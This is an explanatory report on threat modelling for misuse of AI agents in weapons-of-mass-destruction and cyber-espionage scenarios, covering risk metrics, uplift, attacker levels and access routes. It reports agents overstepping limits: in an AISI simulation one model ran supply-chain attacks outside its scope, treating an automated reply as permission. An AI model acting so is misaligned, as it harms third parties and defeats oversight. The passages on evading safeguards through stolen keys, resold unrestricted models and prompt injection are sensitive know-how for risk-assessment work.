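# Threat modelling for high-consequence misuse of AI agents: weapons of mass destruction and cyber espionage

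## What is a threat model for the misuse of an AI agent?

A threat model is a structured written account of who could cause a harm, what steps they would take, what the consequences would be, how likely the harm is, and what would stop it. Threat modelling, the practice of working this out in advance, comes from computer security and national security, and developers of advanced AI now apply it to their own products. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes it as a systematic way to anticipate how hostile people or groups might use AI to cause harm, and to map the routes open to them.

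An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or laboratory software. Misuse means that a person, group or state intends harm and the agent helps cause it. Damage that nobody intended is a separate problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that most developers' safety policies concentrate on a few dangers, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyber attacks. Cyber espionage, the theft of secrets from computer networks, falls under cyber attacks.

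### The parts, shown on a burglary

*Your Security Plan*, a guide from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), introduces threat modelling with the example of a house. The owner asks what is worth protecting, who might take it, how likely that is, how bad the loss would be and how much trouble the protection is worth. The same example can be used for a fuller threat model.

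In a burglary, the threat actor is the burglar, described by skill, resources and motive. A teenager who tries door handles and a professional who has heard about a safe are different actors and need separate treatment. The target is whatever the actor is after, such as the jewellery in the bedroom. The pathway is the ordered steps from intent to harm: pick the house, learn when it is empty, get in, find the jewellery, leave unseen and sell it. A pathway usually has a bottleneck, a step at which most attempts fail. This may be the back door for the teenager and the sale for the professional, since honest dealers ask where jewellery came from. Actor, target and method together make up one scenario.

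The consequence is what the household loses if the burglar succeeds, including things insurance can't replace, such as photographs. The likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens within a stated period, usually a year. Safeguards can prevent the harm (a lock), detect it (an alarm) or limit it (a safe deposit box). The owner has to identify the burglar's pathway before choosing safeguards, because a stronger front door doesn't stop a burglar who comes in at the back. The residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, and the owner has to decide whether to accept it.

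### Risk as three answers

"Likelihood" and "consequence" are still loose words. Much of the field takes its exact version from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, who drew on debates about the safety of nuclear reactors. A risk analysis, in their account, answers three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each scenario *s* therefore comes with a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of such triplets:

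R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here is the burglary in that form, with invented figures.

| Scenario | Chance in a year | Loss | Chance of losing at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief takes a bicycle from the shed | 10% | $400 | 12.1% |
| Burglar enters at the back and takes the jewellery | 2% | $5,000 | 2.1% |
| Professional empties the safe | 0.1% | $50,000 | 0.1% |

The last column is a running total of the chances, starting from the bottom row, on the assumption that no two of these events happen in the same year. Plotting that total against the loss gives what Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve.

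Kaplan and Garrick object to multiplying probability by consequence, because this makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent nuisance. They prefer to speak of probability *and* consequence. Multiplying each chance in the table by its loss and adding the results gives the household an expected loss of $190 a year. Another household that loses $190 every year has the same average, but it doesn't face a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin.

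The table also shows residual risk. Suppose a new lock cuts the chance of the back-door burglary from 2% to 0.5%. The bicycle and the safe are as exposed as before, so the chance of losing at least $400 in a year falls only from 12.1% to 10.6%. Kaplan and Garrick compare safeguards to the choice of vessel for an ocean crossing. The ocean is the same hazard for a rowboat and for the *Queen Elizabeth*, but the risk is much smaller, though never zero, on the liner.

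Nobody can list every scenario, so Kaplan and Garrick say the analyst should add a row for "everything else" and give it a probability like any other, using whatever evidence there is, including the fact that nothing in that row has happened yet. This gives people a specific number to debate, although it may be a poor estimate. For AI, the list grows quickly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combines published lists of actors, targets and types of cyber attack into 560 possible scenarios. It then narrows these by dropping implausible pairings, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence networks, and by favouring cases where history or the abilities of AI give grounds for concern.

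Paté-Cornell (2025) still cites the 1981 definition for the rule that a quantitative analysis must compute both the probability and the consequences of each failure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) works from an international safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. A threat model covers most of the identification and analysis, and the people who judge whether a risk is acceptable start from its results.

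### When the AI system is the attacker's instrument

In software engineering, "threat modelling" usually means the narrower task of finding the ways an intruder could attack a product, so that its makers can block them. The best-known scheme is STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) set out for their colleagues at Microsoft in *The threats to our products*. The letters stand for six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action when nobody can prove it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining permissions one should not have). Engineers check the product's design for each of the six.

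In a threat model of AI misuse, the AI system is a possible tool or accomplice in an attack on someone else, such as a ministry whose network holds secrets or the people of a city, whereas in conventional software threat modelling the product is the target. The developer supplies the AI system and controls some of the safeguards. An AI service could pass a STRIDE review with no flaws and still be a useful weapon, because a customer with a valid account can misuse it without breaking into it.

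The two exercises overlap. The Frontier Model Forum names STRIDE among the schemes that help developers think through AI-assisted cyber attacks, since exploiting a weakness in the victim's software is also a step in the attacker's pathway. AI systems can also be victims of prompt injection, which Bengio and colleagues describe, where an attacker plants malicious input to manipulate the system. If an intruder uses prompt injection to make a company's own agent copy out the company's files, the agent is both the target and the instrument of the attack, and the analyst needs both kinds of threat model.

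### Why an agent differs from a chat model

A chat model gives advice that a person then has to understand, judge and carry out, so much of the difficulty of an attack stays with the human. An agent can also act on its own advice. Bengio and colleagues describe agents as models equipped with tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser, which allow them to make plans and pursue goals with far less human help. In November 2025, one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions.

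This matters most for steps that happen on a computer. If the agent can complete such a step alone, an actor who lacks the skill for it does not have to learn it. Physical steps still require a person or automated equipment to handle the materials, although an agent can do much of the searching, planning and calculation around them.

Agents also run for long periods, so a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise their overall rate of success. If a pathway has 20 steps and a single failure ends the attempt, an agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes about 36% of attempts, while one that succeeds 99% of the time completes about 82%. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues attributed the limits of autonomous attacks to this kind of unreliability: agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and could not recover from simple errors without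 help. A threat model that relies on such a weakness needs frequent checking.

Attackers can also run many copies of an AI agent. A team of human hackers has to sleep and can attend to only so many targets, whereas the Frontier Model Forum points out that fully autonomous systems could work around the clock and on many targets at once. The number of attempts can therefore rise even if each attempt is no better than before, so an analyst who models only the agent's skill will miss part of the risk.

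### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

Uplift is how much AI improves an actor's success, speed or reach over a stated baseline without AI. Murray and colleagues split the risk of a cyber attack into the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. AI can raise any of these. They distinguish capability uplift, which makes attacks better, from throughput uplift, which increases the number of attacks.

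Suppose 20 groups each try 10 times a year to break into a certain kind of company, and a developer is about to release a new agent. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Success rate | Successful intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 200 | 2% | 4 |
| AI tools already on the market | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| New agent, same number of attempts | 200 | 6% | 12 |
| New agent, 15 attempts per group | 300 | 6% | 18 |

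The new agent triples the success rate and raises the yearly total from 4 intrusions to 18 compared with a world without AI. It adds one percentage point to the success rate and 8 intrusions to the total compared with the tools attackers already have. Those 8 intrusions are its marginal risk, the risk that one model or deployment adds to what already exists. Most of them come from the extra attempts, since the agent would add only 2 intrusions if the number of attempts stayed at 200.

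The same agent can look alarming or nearly harmless depending on the baseline, which the reader may never see. Murray and colleagues calculate marginal risk from a baseline with little or no AI, while Bengio and colleagues describe it as the risk a model adds beyond existing models and other technologies. Amazon's safety policy, as quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, refers to uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". For a decision about one release, the sensible comparison is with existing tools, because they would remain available even if the agent were withheld.

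Comparing each release only with the previous one can hide a cumulative rise in risk. If five consecutive releases each add one percentage point to a 2% success rate for attackers, the rate reaches 7%, yet the developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk each time. Only the fixed baseline without AI shows the total increase, which is a good reason to publish both figures. The baseline must also specify the actor, because help that turns a novice into a competent intruder may do very little for an intelligence service.

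### Rare catastrophes and frequent thefts

Kaplan and Garrick's triplets can describe a CBRN attack as easily as an act of cyber espionage, but the two differ in the evidence for the likelihood *p* and the units of the consequence *x*.

CBRN attacks are rare and potentially enormous. Suppose an AI agent doubled the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The chance of 50 years without such an attack would fall from 99.5% to 99.0%, so decades without one would provide almost no evidence about whether the agent had made a difference. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on the risk from biological weapons. Below that bound, analysts have to rely on judgement. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, and they argue that analysts have only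 probability to work with when data are scarce.

Computer intrusions are frequent enough that a rise from 10 a year to 18 could show up in good records within a few years. But victims of espionage often don't know that anything was stolen. Even a clear rise in recorded attacks does not prove that AI caused it because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, better detection can produce the same rise.

Consequences are also hard to measure on a single scale. Deaths can be counted, but for cyber attacks Murray and colleagues measure damage in US dollars, which works well for ransom payments and repair bills but poorly for espionage. A thief who copies a design or a negotiating position leaves the original in place, and the harm may surface years later, in a lost contract or less leverage in a crisis. Kaplan and Garrick allow the damage *x* to have several dimensions, so an analyst can record deaths,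 money and lost secrets separately.

Uplift also adds up differently in CBRN and cyber misuse. A single group that completes a CBRN pathway only because of AI help may account for nearly all the harm in the threat model. In cyber operations, the harm may instead build up over thousands of slightly better attempts, each unremarkable by itself. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question how developers should define uplift when it is spread over many attackers.

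## Who might misuse an agent, and how would they get access to one?

A misuse scenario needs a specific attacker. To find scenarios, analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and ask how an AI agent might help someone cause it. They can also start with what the agent does well and ask who would want to abuse it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) notes that effective threat modelling usually combines the two approaches.

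### Grading the attackers

For cyber attacks, analysts often use the five levels of "operational capacity" (OC) from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Sella Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND on how to stop thieves from copying an AI model's parameters. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions. Each row of the table gives roughly the upper limit of a level.

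| Level | People and time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional experience, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
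| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

The OC levels describe operations, so a state does not have a single fixed level. The most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets.

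RAND's team interviewed 32 experts for the study and acknowledged that using one scale simplifies a lot, since it combines money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access into a single number. OC3 is the most mixed level, grouping a disgruntled employee with a crime syndicate because defending against either takes a similar investment. This grouping is awkward for AI misuse, since an agent could do far more for an employee who has access but can't hack than for a syndicate that already employs hackers. There is also little public evidence about the upper levels. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

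CBRN misuse needs a separate scale, because neither money nor computer skill makes a person competent with dangerous materials. Four levels are enough for most purposes: a novice, a person with relevant scientific training, an organised group with money and several specialists, and a state with a dedicated programme. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, was at the third level. Unlike RAND's levels, these have no fixed budgets or staff numbers, so an analyst also has to describe the actor in words.

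The kind of help that matters depends on the actor's skill. The Frontier Model Forum gives the examples of help with known chemical weapons for people of low or moderate skill and help with novel biological weapons for the highly skilled. A novice mostly needs explanation and correction, while a specialist might need new science. Developers concentrate on the possibility that people with limited resources could gain abilities that only a few well-resourced actors had before.

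An actor may need a rating on both scales, because skill in one area doesn't imply skill in the other. A terrorist organisation that reaches OC3 in hacking, for example, may be a novice in the laboratory.

### From hundreds of combinations to nine

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, show how a team can choose among cyber scenarios. The work came from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. As in their companion paper on method, the researchers combined actors, targets and types of attack. They took the actors from RAND's scale and sorted targets into four groups:

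- organisations with money or valuable data, such as banks and hospitals
- government, defence and communications
- energy, water and other industrial facilities
- transport and emergency services.

The work on methods started from a list based on real attempts to use AI in attacks. Security experts then helped turn single steps, such as phishing (tricking people with deceptive messages), into complete attacks.

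To narrow down the combinations, the team favoured attacks that have been common in the past, such as ransomware against companies, and removed unrealistic pairings and near-duplicates. It kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a real difference to the success, number or reach of attacks.

Six of the nine surviving scenarios involve targets with money or data, and range from an amateur's phishing campaign to ransomware attacks by professional criminals. Of the other three, two involve sabotage of infrastructure by OC4 actors and one involves espionage by an OC5 actor. The ransomware and sabotage scenarios each pair a small target with a large one, so the researchers could see whether AI lets the same attackers take on better-defended victims.

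This list has gaps that anyone reusing it should consider. Transport and emergency services had their own target group, but none of the nine scenarios covers them. Espionage appears only at OC5, although RAND places many intelligence agencies at OC4 and industrial spies at OC3. A developer who adopted the nine scenarios unchanged would therefore model only the rarest espionage operations.

The rules can also discard scenarios that analysts should keep. Past prevalence is a poor guide when a new tool makes a rare attack easy, and filtering by it would remove almost every scenario involving CBRN weapons. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a risk can be credible even when it is unlikely, and that catastrophic potential justifies including some improbable scenarios. A realism rule could wrongly exclude hobbyists from attacks on a power station, because they generally can't carry one out without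 AI. Analysts want to know whether hobbyists could do it with an agent, so they should apply the rule to the actor and the agent together.

Selecting scenarios by expected uplift is partly circular, because the analyst's guess about uplift decides which scenarios anyone examines. Murray and colleagues kept nine scenarios, and later estimated that the AI systems of the time provided uplift in only seven of them. They may also have misjudged some of the scenarios they discarded, for which they made no estimates.

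Removing duplicate scenarios can hide differences that matter to a developer. Two ransomware attacks may look identical to the victim, even though the developer could have closed the stolen account used in one but could not have shut off the downloaded model used in the other. Developers can guard against this with little effort by recording why they discarded each scenario and reopening it when a new model casts doubt on that reason.

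### Five routes to an agent

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of an AI system's dangerous capabilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they run a modified open-weight model. This keeps the estimates simple but leaves out how the attacker obtained the agent, which largely determines what the developer can do about the misuse.

| Route | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop |
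|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Requests, payment details, patterns of use | Individual requests or the whole account |
| Vetted access with fewer restrictions | The same, plus a checked identity and a stated purpose | The whole account, but fewer individual requests |
| Stolen account or key | Requests that appear to come from the victim | The account or key, once someone notices the theft |
| Resold access | Requests from several buyers, possibly mixed together | The reseller's accounts, though buyers may find another seller |
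| Open-weight model | Nothing after the download | Nothing after the download |

State-linked spies also use ordinary accounts. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* summarises a report from Google's threat intelligence group for the third quarter of 2026. One espionage group linked to China used Google's Gemini model to design an automated system for probing networks. Google saw only attempts to build the system, and disabled the group's accounts and other assets. Another China-linked group used a tool that let it switch between Claude, Gemini and Codex, which come from three different developers. Each developer may then see only part of the work, and that part may look harmless.

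Developers give vetted users, such as security testers and researchers, help that they refuse to everyone else, because these users' work can require it. The developer knows more about these users but applies fewer automatic safeguards to them, so a dishonest employee or a stolen login at a vetted organisation is a serious threat. Restricting access also achieves less if outsiders can build a substitute. In October 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of whether coding agents can recreate biological AI tools from limited published information, and considered the implications for controls on who may use the originals.

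Thieves often gain access through a stolen API key, a secret code that lets a program use an AI service, with the use billed to the key's owner. Google found one server that attackers used to manage more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled several cases in 2026 in which intruders broke into a company's cloud systems and ran up charges for computing and AI use. Some victims lost more than $100,000 in a day, and in the worst cases the total reached $1 million, as much as the entire budget of an OC3 operation.

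Theft on that scale is easy to notice. In one case, a network of hijacked computers made millions of requests in about 24 hours before the owner or provider cancelled the credentials. A spy who sends a few hundred requests a day through a key stolen from a busy company would be much harder to find, and Google's figures can't show how often that happens.

Stolen access is also sold to others. Google describes underground shops, which it calls "LLM Mixers", that resell the use of leading models and of models with their restrictions removed, for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens (the word fragments in which a model processes text). Google considers the cost of good models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI, and a cheap supplier lowers it. Buyers also don't need the skill to steal access themselves, so a CBRN novice with no hacking ability could use the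 same shops as a criminal.

Developers lose control of an open-weight model once they release it. AISI's comparison of cyber abilities found that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, although the network had no active defenders. These results don't show whether attackers blocked from closed models actually switch to open ones, but they suggest that switching would set attackers back by months rather than years.

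Someone could also get access to a closed model by stealing its parameters. RAND judged that a thief could then easily abuse the model without restrictions or monitoring, since the main requirements would be computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture.

Attackers can use several routes to access models at once. Google found a framework for attacking web applications that its operator had connected to several leading commercial models and to models running locally. If one supplier closes an account, such an attacker may lose some ability but still be able to continue.

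### What the deployment adds

The threat model has to describe the whole deployment, because the tools, permissions and other features around a model determine which steps of a pathway it can complete. Two products built on the same model can therefore belong in different scenarios.

An agent's tools determine which actions it can take. An agent with a browser can research a target or open an account, while one with a terminal can run the programs it writes. In the CBRN case, access to specialist biological software could let an agent go beyond general advice and perform analysis that a novice couldn't. The analyst should mark each step in the pathway that a tool lets the agent complete without a person.

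An agent's permissions determine whose systems it can act on. A coding assistant used inside a company may be able to read and change the company's private code. In attacks on cryptocurrency organisations in 2026, suspected North Korean hackers altered a coding assistant's settings so that starting it would install a backdoor, Help Net Security reported, citing Google's findings. Broad permissions therefore add a scenario in which an outsider misuses an innocent user's agent.

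Memory lets an agent carry information between sessions, including which attempts failed. This can help an attacker split a long operation into short sessions that each look ordinary. A developer who checks each conversation separately might miss the pattern, so a deployment with memory needs monitoring that follows the account over time.

How long an agent can run affects how difficult a task it can finish. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes tests that AISI published in December 2026, which used a simulated company network with strong defences. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in every completed run, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A service that ended sessions after eight hours would have interrupted a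 typical run by either model, but this would achieve little if the attacker could save the agent's notes and continue in a new session.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position than intended, so real targets could be harder. But both costs are well within the $1,000 budget of an OC1 operation. RAND's scale measures people, time and money, on the assumption that skilled work requires skilled workers. Once an agent does some of that work, a small budget no longer rules out a larger operation, so the analyst should grade the actor both with and without the agent.

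Resale prices make the budget even less certain. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, which would cost from about $7 to $1,828 at the prices Google found. The cheapest access probably isn't to the best model, so neither end of the range is a reliable estimate for this attack.

Running agents in parallel gives an attacker more attempts. If one agent has a 2% chance of success, 50 agents have about a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, assuming their failures are independent. Copies of the same model may well fail for the same reason, which would make the figure lower. Running many agents can also attract attention. Google says that the automated attack frameworks now in use sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch. This is a bigger drawback for a spy who wants to stay hidden for a year than for a thief who needs an hour.

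A developer can't count on controlling all of the software that turns its model into an agent. Google found attackers using open-source agent frameworks and experimenting with ones they had built themselves. If a company sells plain access to its model through an API, its threat model should assume that a capable customer will add tools, memory and parallel copies.

### When the agent does harm that nobody requested

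Agents complicate the definition of misuse because they sometimes attack targets that their users never chose. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a simulation of this problem that AISI published in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra had a security test to carry out, but in 29.2% of runs it completed a supply chain attack (tampering with a product that other people install) on software outside the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did this in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

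The agents worked in an isolated environment, so they harmed no real systems. AISI had turned off the classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI had also given Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts before the model proposed the attack. Even when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

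Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An honest user who read the question could have said no, but asking permission offers little protection against misuse because a malicious user would say yes.

AISI warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. But agents had already taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in July 2026, during one of AISI's own cyber tests. OpenAI explains that the agents were allowed to attack only simulated networks but had live internet access to download tools. Nobody had explicitly told them how they could use that access, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause.

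A misuse model should include actions that an agent takes without being asked, whenever the person directing it intends harm. Suppose a criminal sends an agent to steal one company's customer records. The agent can't get in directly, so it tampers with software that thousands of companies install. The attack is now more likely to reach the records, and it has many more victims than the criminal planned. An analyst who models only the criminal's instructions will underestimate both the attack's chance of success and the harm it causes.

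When an agent carries out an attack that an honest security tester did not intend, the event is an accident with no threat actor. A misuse threat model should still include it if testers have less restricted access, because some of the same safeguards protect against both accidents and misuse. OpenAI's standard safeguards are supposed to block this kind of attack whether or not the user wants it. A developer that removes such safeguards for trusted customers therefore weakens its protection against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the agent. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI treats these as two pathways to severe cyber harm and says its safeguards must cover both.

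If an agent attacks someone while doing an ordinary office task for an honest user, that belongs in a separate threat model for accidents and loss of control. Counting it as misuse would lead the developer to check customers' identities and motives, which would not prevent it.

AISI's 29.2% figure is good evidence that the threat model should include this scenario, and it can be used to compare the three AI models under the same conditions. It is not the probability that a customer's agent will attack a stranger. To estimate that, a developer would have to rerun the tests with its safeguards on and with the tools, permissions and instructions that customers use.

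## Where could an agent help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack?

Analysts can describe almost any CBRN attack in five stages. In planning, the attacker chooses a weapon and a target and works out what the later stages will require. Acquisition means obtaining materials, equipment and a place to work. Production turns the materials into a weapon, and delivery exposes the victims to it. The fifth stage, avoiding detection, runs throughout the others, because a supplier, a neighbour or the police may notice something at any point.

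An agent could help at every stage of an attack, at least by searching for and summarising information. How much that help matters depends on what would otherwise stop the attacker, which differs greatly between the four types of weapon.

### What stands in the way of each weapon

The barriers fall into four groups. Knowledge is knowing what to do, and practical skill is being able to do it by hand. Materials are whatever the attacker has to buy, make or steal. Organisation means coordinating people, money and stages of work for months or years, usually in secret. The table gives a rough ranking for attackers without state backing.

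| Weapon | Main barrier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Materials | Only large industrial plants can make the essential material, and states guard it |
| Radiological | Materials | Regulators control the strongest radioactive sources, while the device itself takes far less skill than a nuclear weapon |
| Chemical | Organisation | Harm depends on quantity, so a mass attack requires production and delivery on a large scale |
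| Biological | Practical skill | Much of the equipment is ordinary, but work with living material takes training |

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. States that make it spend many years building large plants, which inspectors and intelligence services look for. Even with flawless instructions, a group can't build a weapon without fissile material, and an agent can't supply that in text. A state that already has the material might use AI to speed up engineering that it could do anyway. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) warn that AI could enable more sophisticated or destabilising capabilities for states and other groups.

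Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Hospitals and factories use radioactive sources, so the material is in many more places than fissile material and is easier to obtain. But obtaining it is still the main obstacle for most would-be attackers. For both nuclear and radiological weapons, a developer learns little by testing whether its agent can explain the physics. Help with theft, fraud or smuggling would be more worrying, and a request for it might not look like a question about weapons.

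Chemical weapons don't multiply as pathogens do, so an attacker who wants thousands of victims has to make a large amount and spread it effectively. For a small attack, the larger obstacles may be getting controlled ingredients and practical skill. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites figures that put Aum Shinrikyo's spending on weapons of mass destruction at about $60 million in today's money. Despite that spending, the sect failed several times to make biological weapons before it turned to a chemical one, and its attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people.

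AI developers give biology the most attention, and the table shows only some of the reasons. Some pathogens spread from person to person, so the harm doesn't depend on how much the attacker can make. Medicine and research use much of the same equipment and material that an attacker would need, which limits how tightly governments can control them. That leaves knowledge and skill as barriers, and an AI model might be able to pass these on. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, concludes that biological risks increasingly resemble a hybrid of the nuclear and cyber domains, though distinct from both. The comparison fits AI misuse well because the possible harm is on a nuclear scale and part of the work can be done on a computer.

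Chemical risks get less attention than biological ones, and Bengio and colleagues note that they have also been evaluated less. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has the same imbalance. For biological weapons, Beam's developer considered the model's knowledge, its work as an agent, its refusals and its effect on human performance. For chemical weapons, the developer used a set of multiple-choice questions, on which the models it compared scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, while guessing would score 25%. The developer cautions that a high score doesn't demonstrate an ability to make a chemical weapon. Chemical misuse may therefore get little public attention as much because the evidence is thin as because the risk is low.

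### Why help at a hard step matters most

Bottleneck analysis asks whether AI helps at the steps where most attempts fail. If an attack needs every stage to succeed, its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Raising one stage's probability of success from *p* to *p′* multiplies the attack's overall probability of success by *p′*/*p*. This ratio is small when *p* is already high and can be very large when *p* is low.

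A hypothetical group has an 80% chance of planning soundly, 50% of succeeding at acquisition, 2% at production, 20% at delivery and 50% at avoiding detection. In this example, AI adds ten percentage points to the group's chance at one stage or another.

| Effect of AI | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| No help | 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250 |
| Planning rises from 80% to 90% | 0.09%, or about 1 in 1,110 |
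| Production rises from 2% to 12% | 0.48%, or about 1 in 210 |
| Production rises from 2% to 12% and delivery from 20% to 30% | 0.72%, or about 1 in 140 |

Raising the chance of success at the planning stage by ten percentage points makes the whole attack one-eighth more likely to succeed, while the same increase at the production stage makes it six times as likely. Even perfect planning would raise the attack's overall chance of success to only 0.1%. A chatbot's ability to write excellent plans may therefore be alarming but add very little to the risk.

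The same arithmetic applies to a nuclear attack. If a group has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting fissile material, its chance of success would still be only 1 in 100,000 even if an agent made every other stage certain.

In practice, a group can often retry a failed step, and the stages aren't independent, since people who plan badly probably also work badly in a laboratory. Once production becomes easier, delivery may become the bottleneck that stops most attempts. The bottleneck also differs between a trained biologist and a novice.

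Help at an easy step can also let a group avoid a hard one. A planner who understands the options better might choose a weapon within the group's abilities, or recruit the person it lacks. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the kind of multiple-choice test used on Beam, similarly argues that some knowledge helps people get past the barriers of materials and equipment, which critics regard as the true bottleneck in biology. It adds that laboratory automation and outsourcing may lower those barriers anyway. An analyst should therefore check whether AI changes the steps an attacker would take before multiplying the probabilities of success at the original steps.

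Many of the experts whom Righetti interviewed rejected the idea of one decisive barrier in biology. They compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, where an attack gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. Removing one defence doesn't guarantee success, but removing two can help an attacker much more than removing either alone, as the last row of the table shows.

### Discovery, laboratory coaching and operational planning

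Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), studied in detail a scenario in which up to five people, acting without a state or a terrorist organisation, try to start an epidemic. He identified three kinds of help that would matter and set a threshold for each, meaning a test result that would show that an AI system had weakened a barrier. He uses the thresholds to estimate the yearly risk, but developers can also use them separately to know what to look for.

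**Discovery** means identifying a pathogen that could cause an epidemic, either by finding a new one or by combining sensitive results scattered through the literature. Righetti rates this step as hard because even specialists would struggle to find something new. His threshold would be met if experts using AI produced a design that most members of a government-appointed panel considered likely to rival COVID-19.

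The published evidence is still well short of that, though it is getting closer. According to Bengio and colleagues, by February 2026 researchers had used a biological AI model to generate a substantially modified virus, though it infects bacteria, not people. AI-generated designs also often fail when tested. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reported that result and a warning from Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND report on safeguards, that AI in biology was advancing very fast. She added that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

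**Laboratory coaching** helps someone make a known pathogen by filling gaps in instructions, working out why an experiment failed and teaching manual technique. Righetti rates this as hard too, with limited evidence and only moderate agreement among experts. An AI system would cross his threshold if a randomised trial found that it raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who completed the whole laboratory procedure within three months.

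Righetti estimates that, of the people who would put a month into such a project, about a third would persist for three months and only 8% for a year. An agent that took two years to coach a novice to competence would help very few of them, because most would have already given up or chosen an easier form of violence.

Models already give good written advice on laboratory work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found them up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Models first wrote workable instructions for complex procedures in late 2024, and the institute confirmed in a laboratory that some of them worked. Laboratory trials have begun to test separately whether novices can turn such advice into results.

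**Operational planning** covers getting materials and working for months without attracting attention, including from companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. Righetti rates this as a medium step for this scenario, and here the experts largely agree. His threshold is met if, in a trial, graduates with AI take no more than two weeks to write a plan that a panel of national security judges scores at seven out of nine on average.

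There is less direct evidence for this kind of help than for the other two. Researchers can ask experts to judge a written plan, but they can't ethically test whether someone could carry it out with real suppliers and without being stopped by police. This kind of help may also be harder for safeguards to detect, because a request to schedule deliveries or manage a small budget looks the same whatever the project, while a question about a dangerous pathogen mentions biology.

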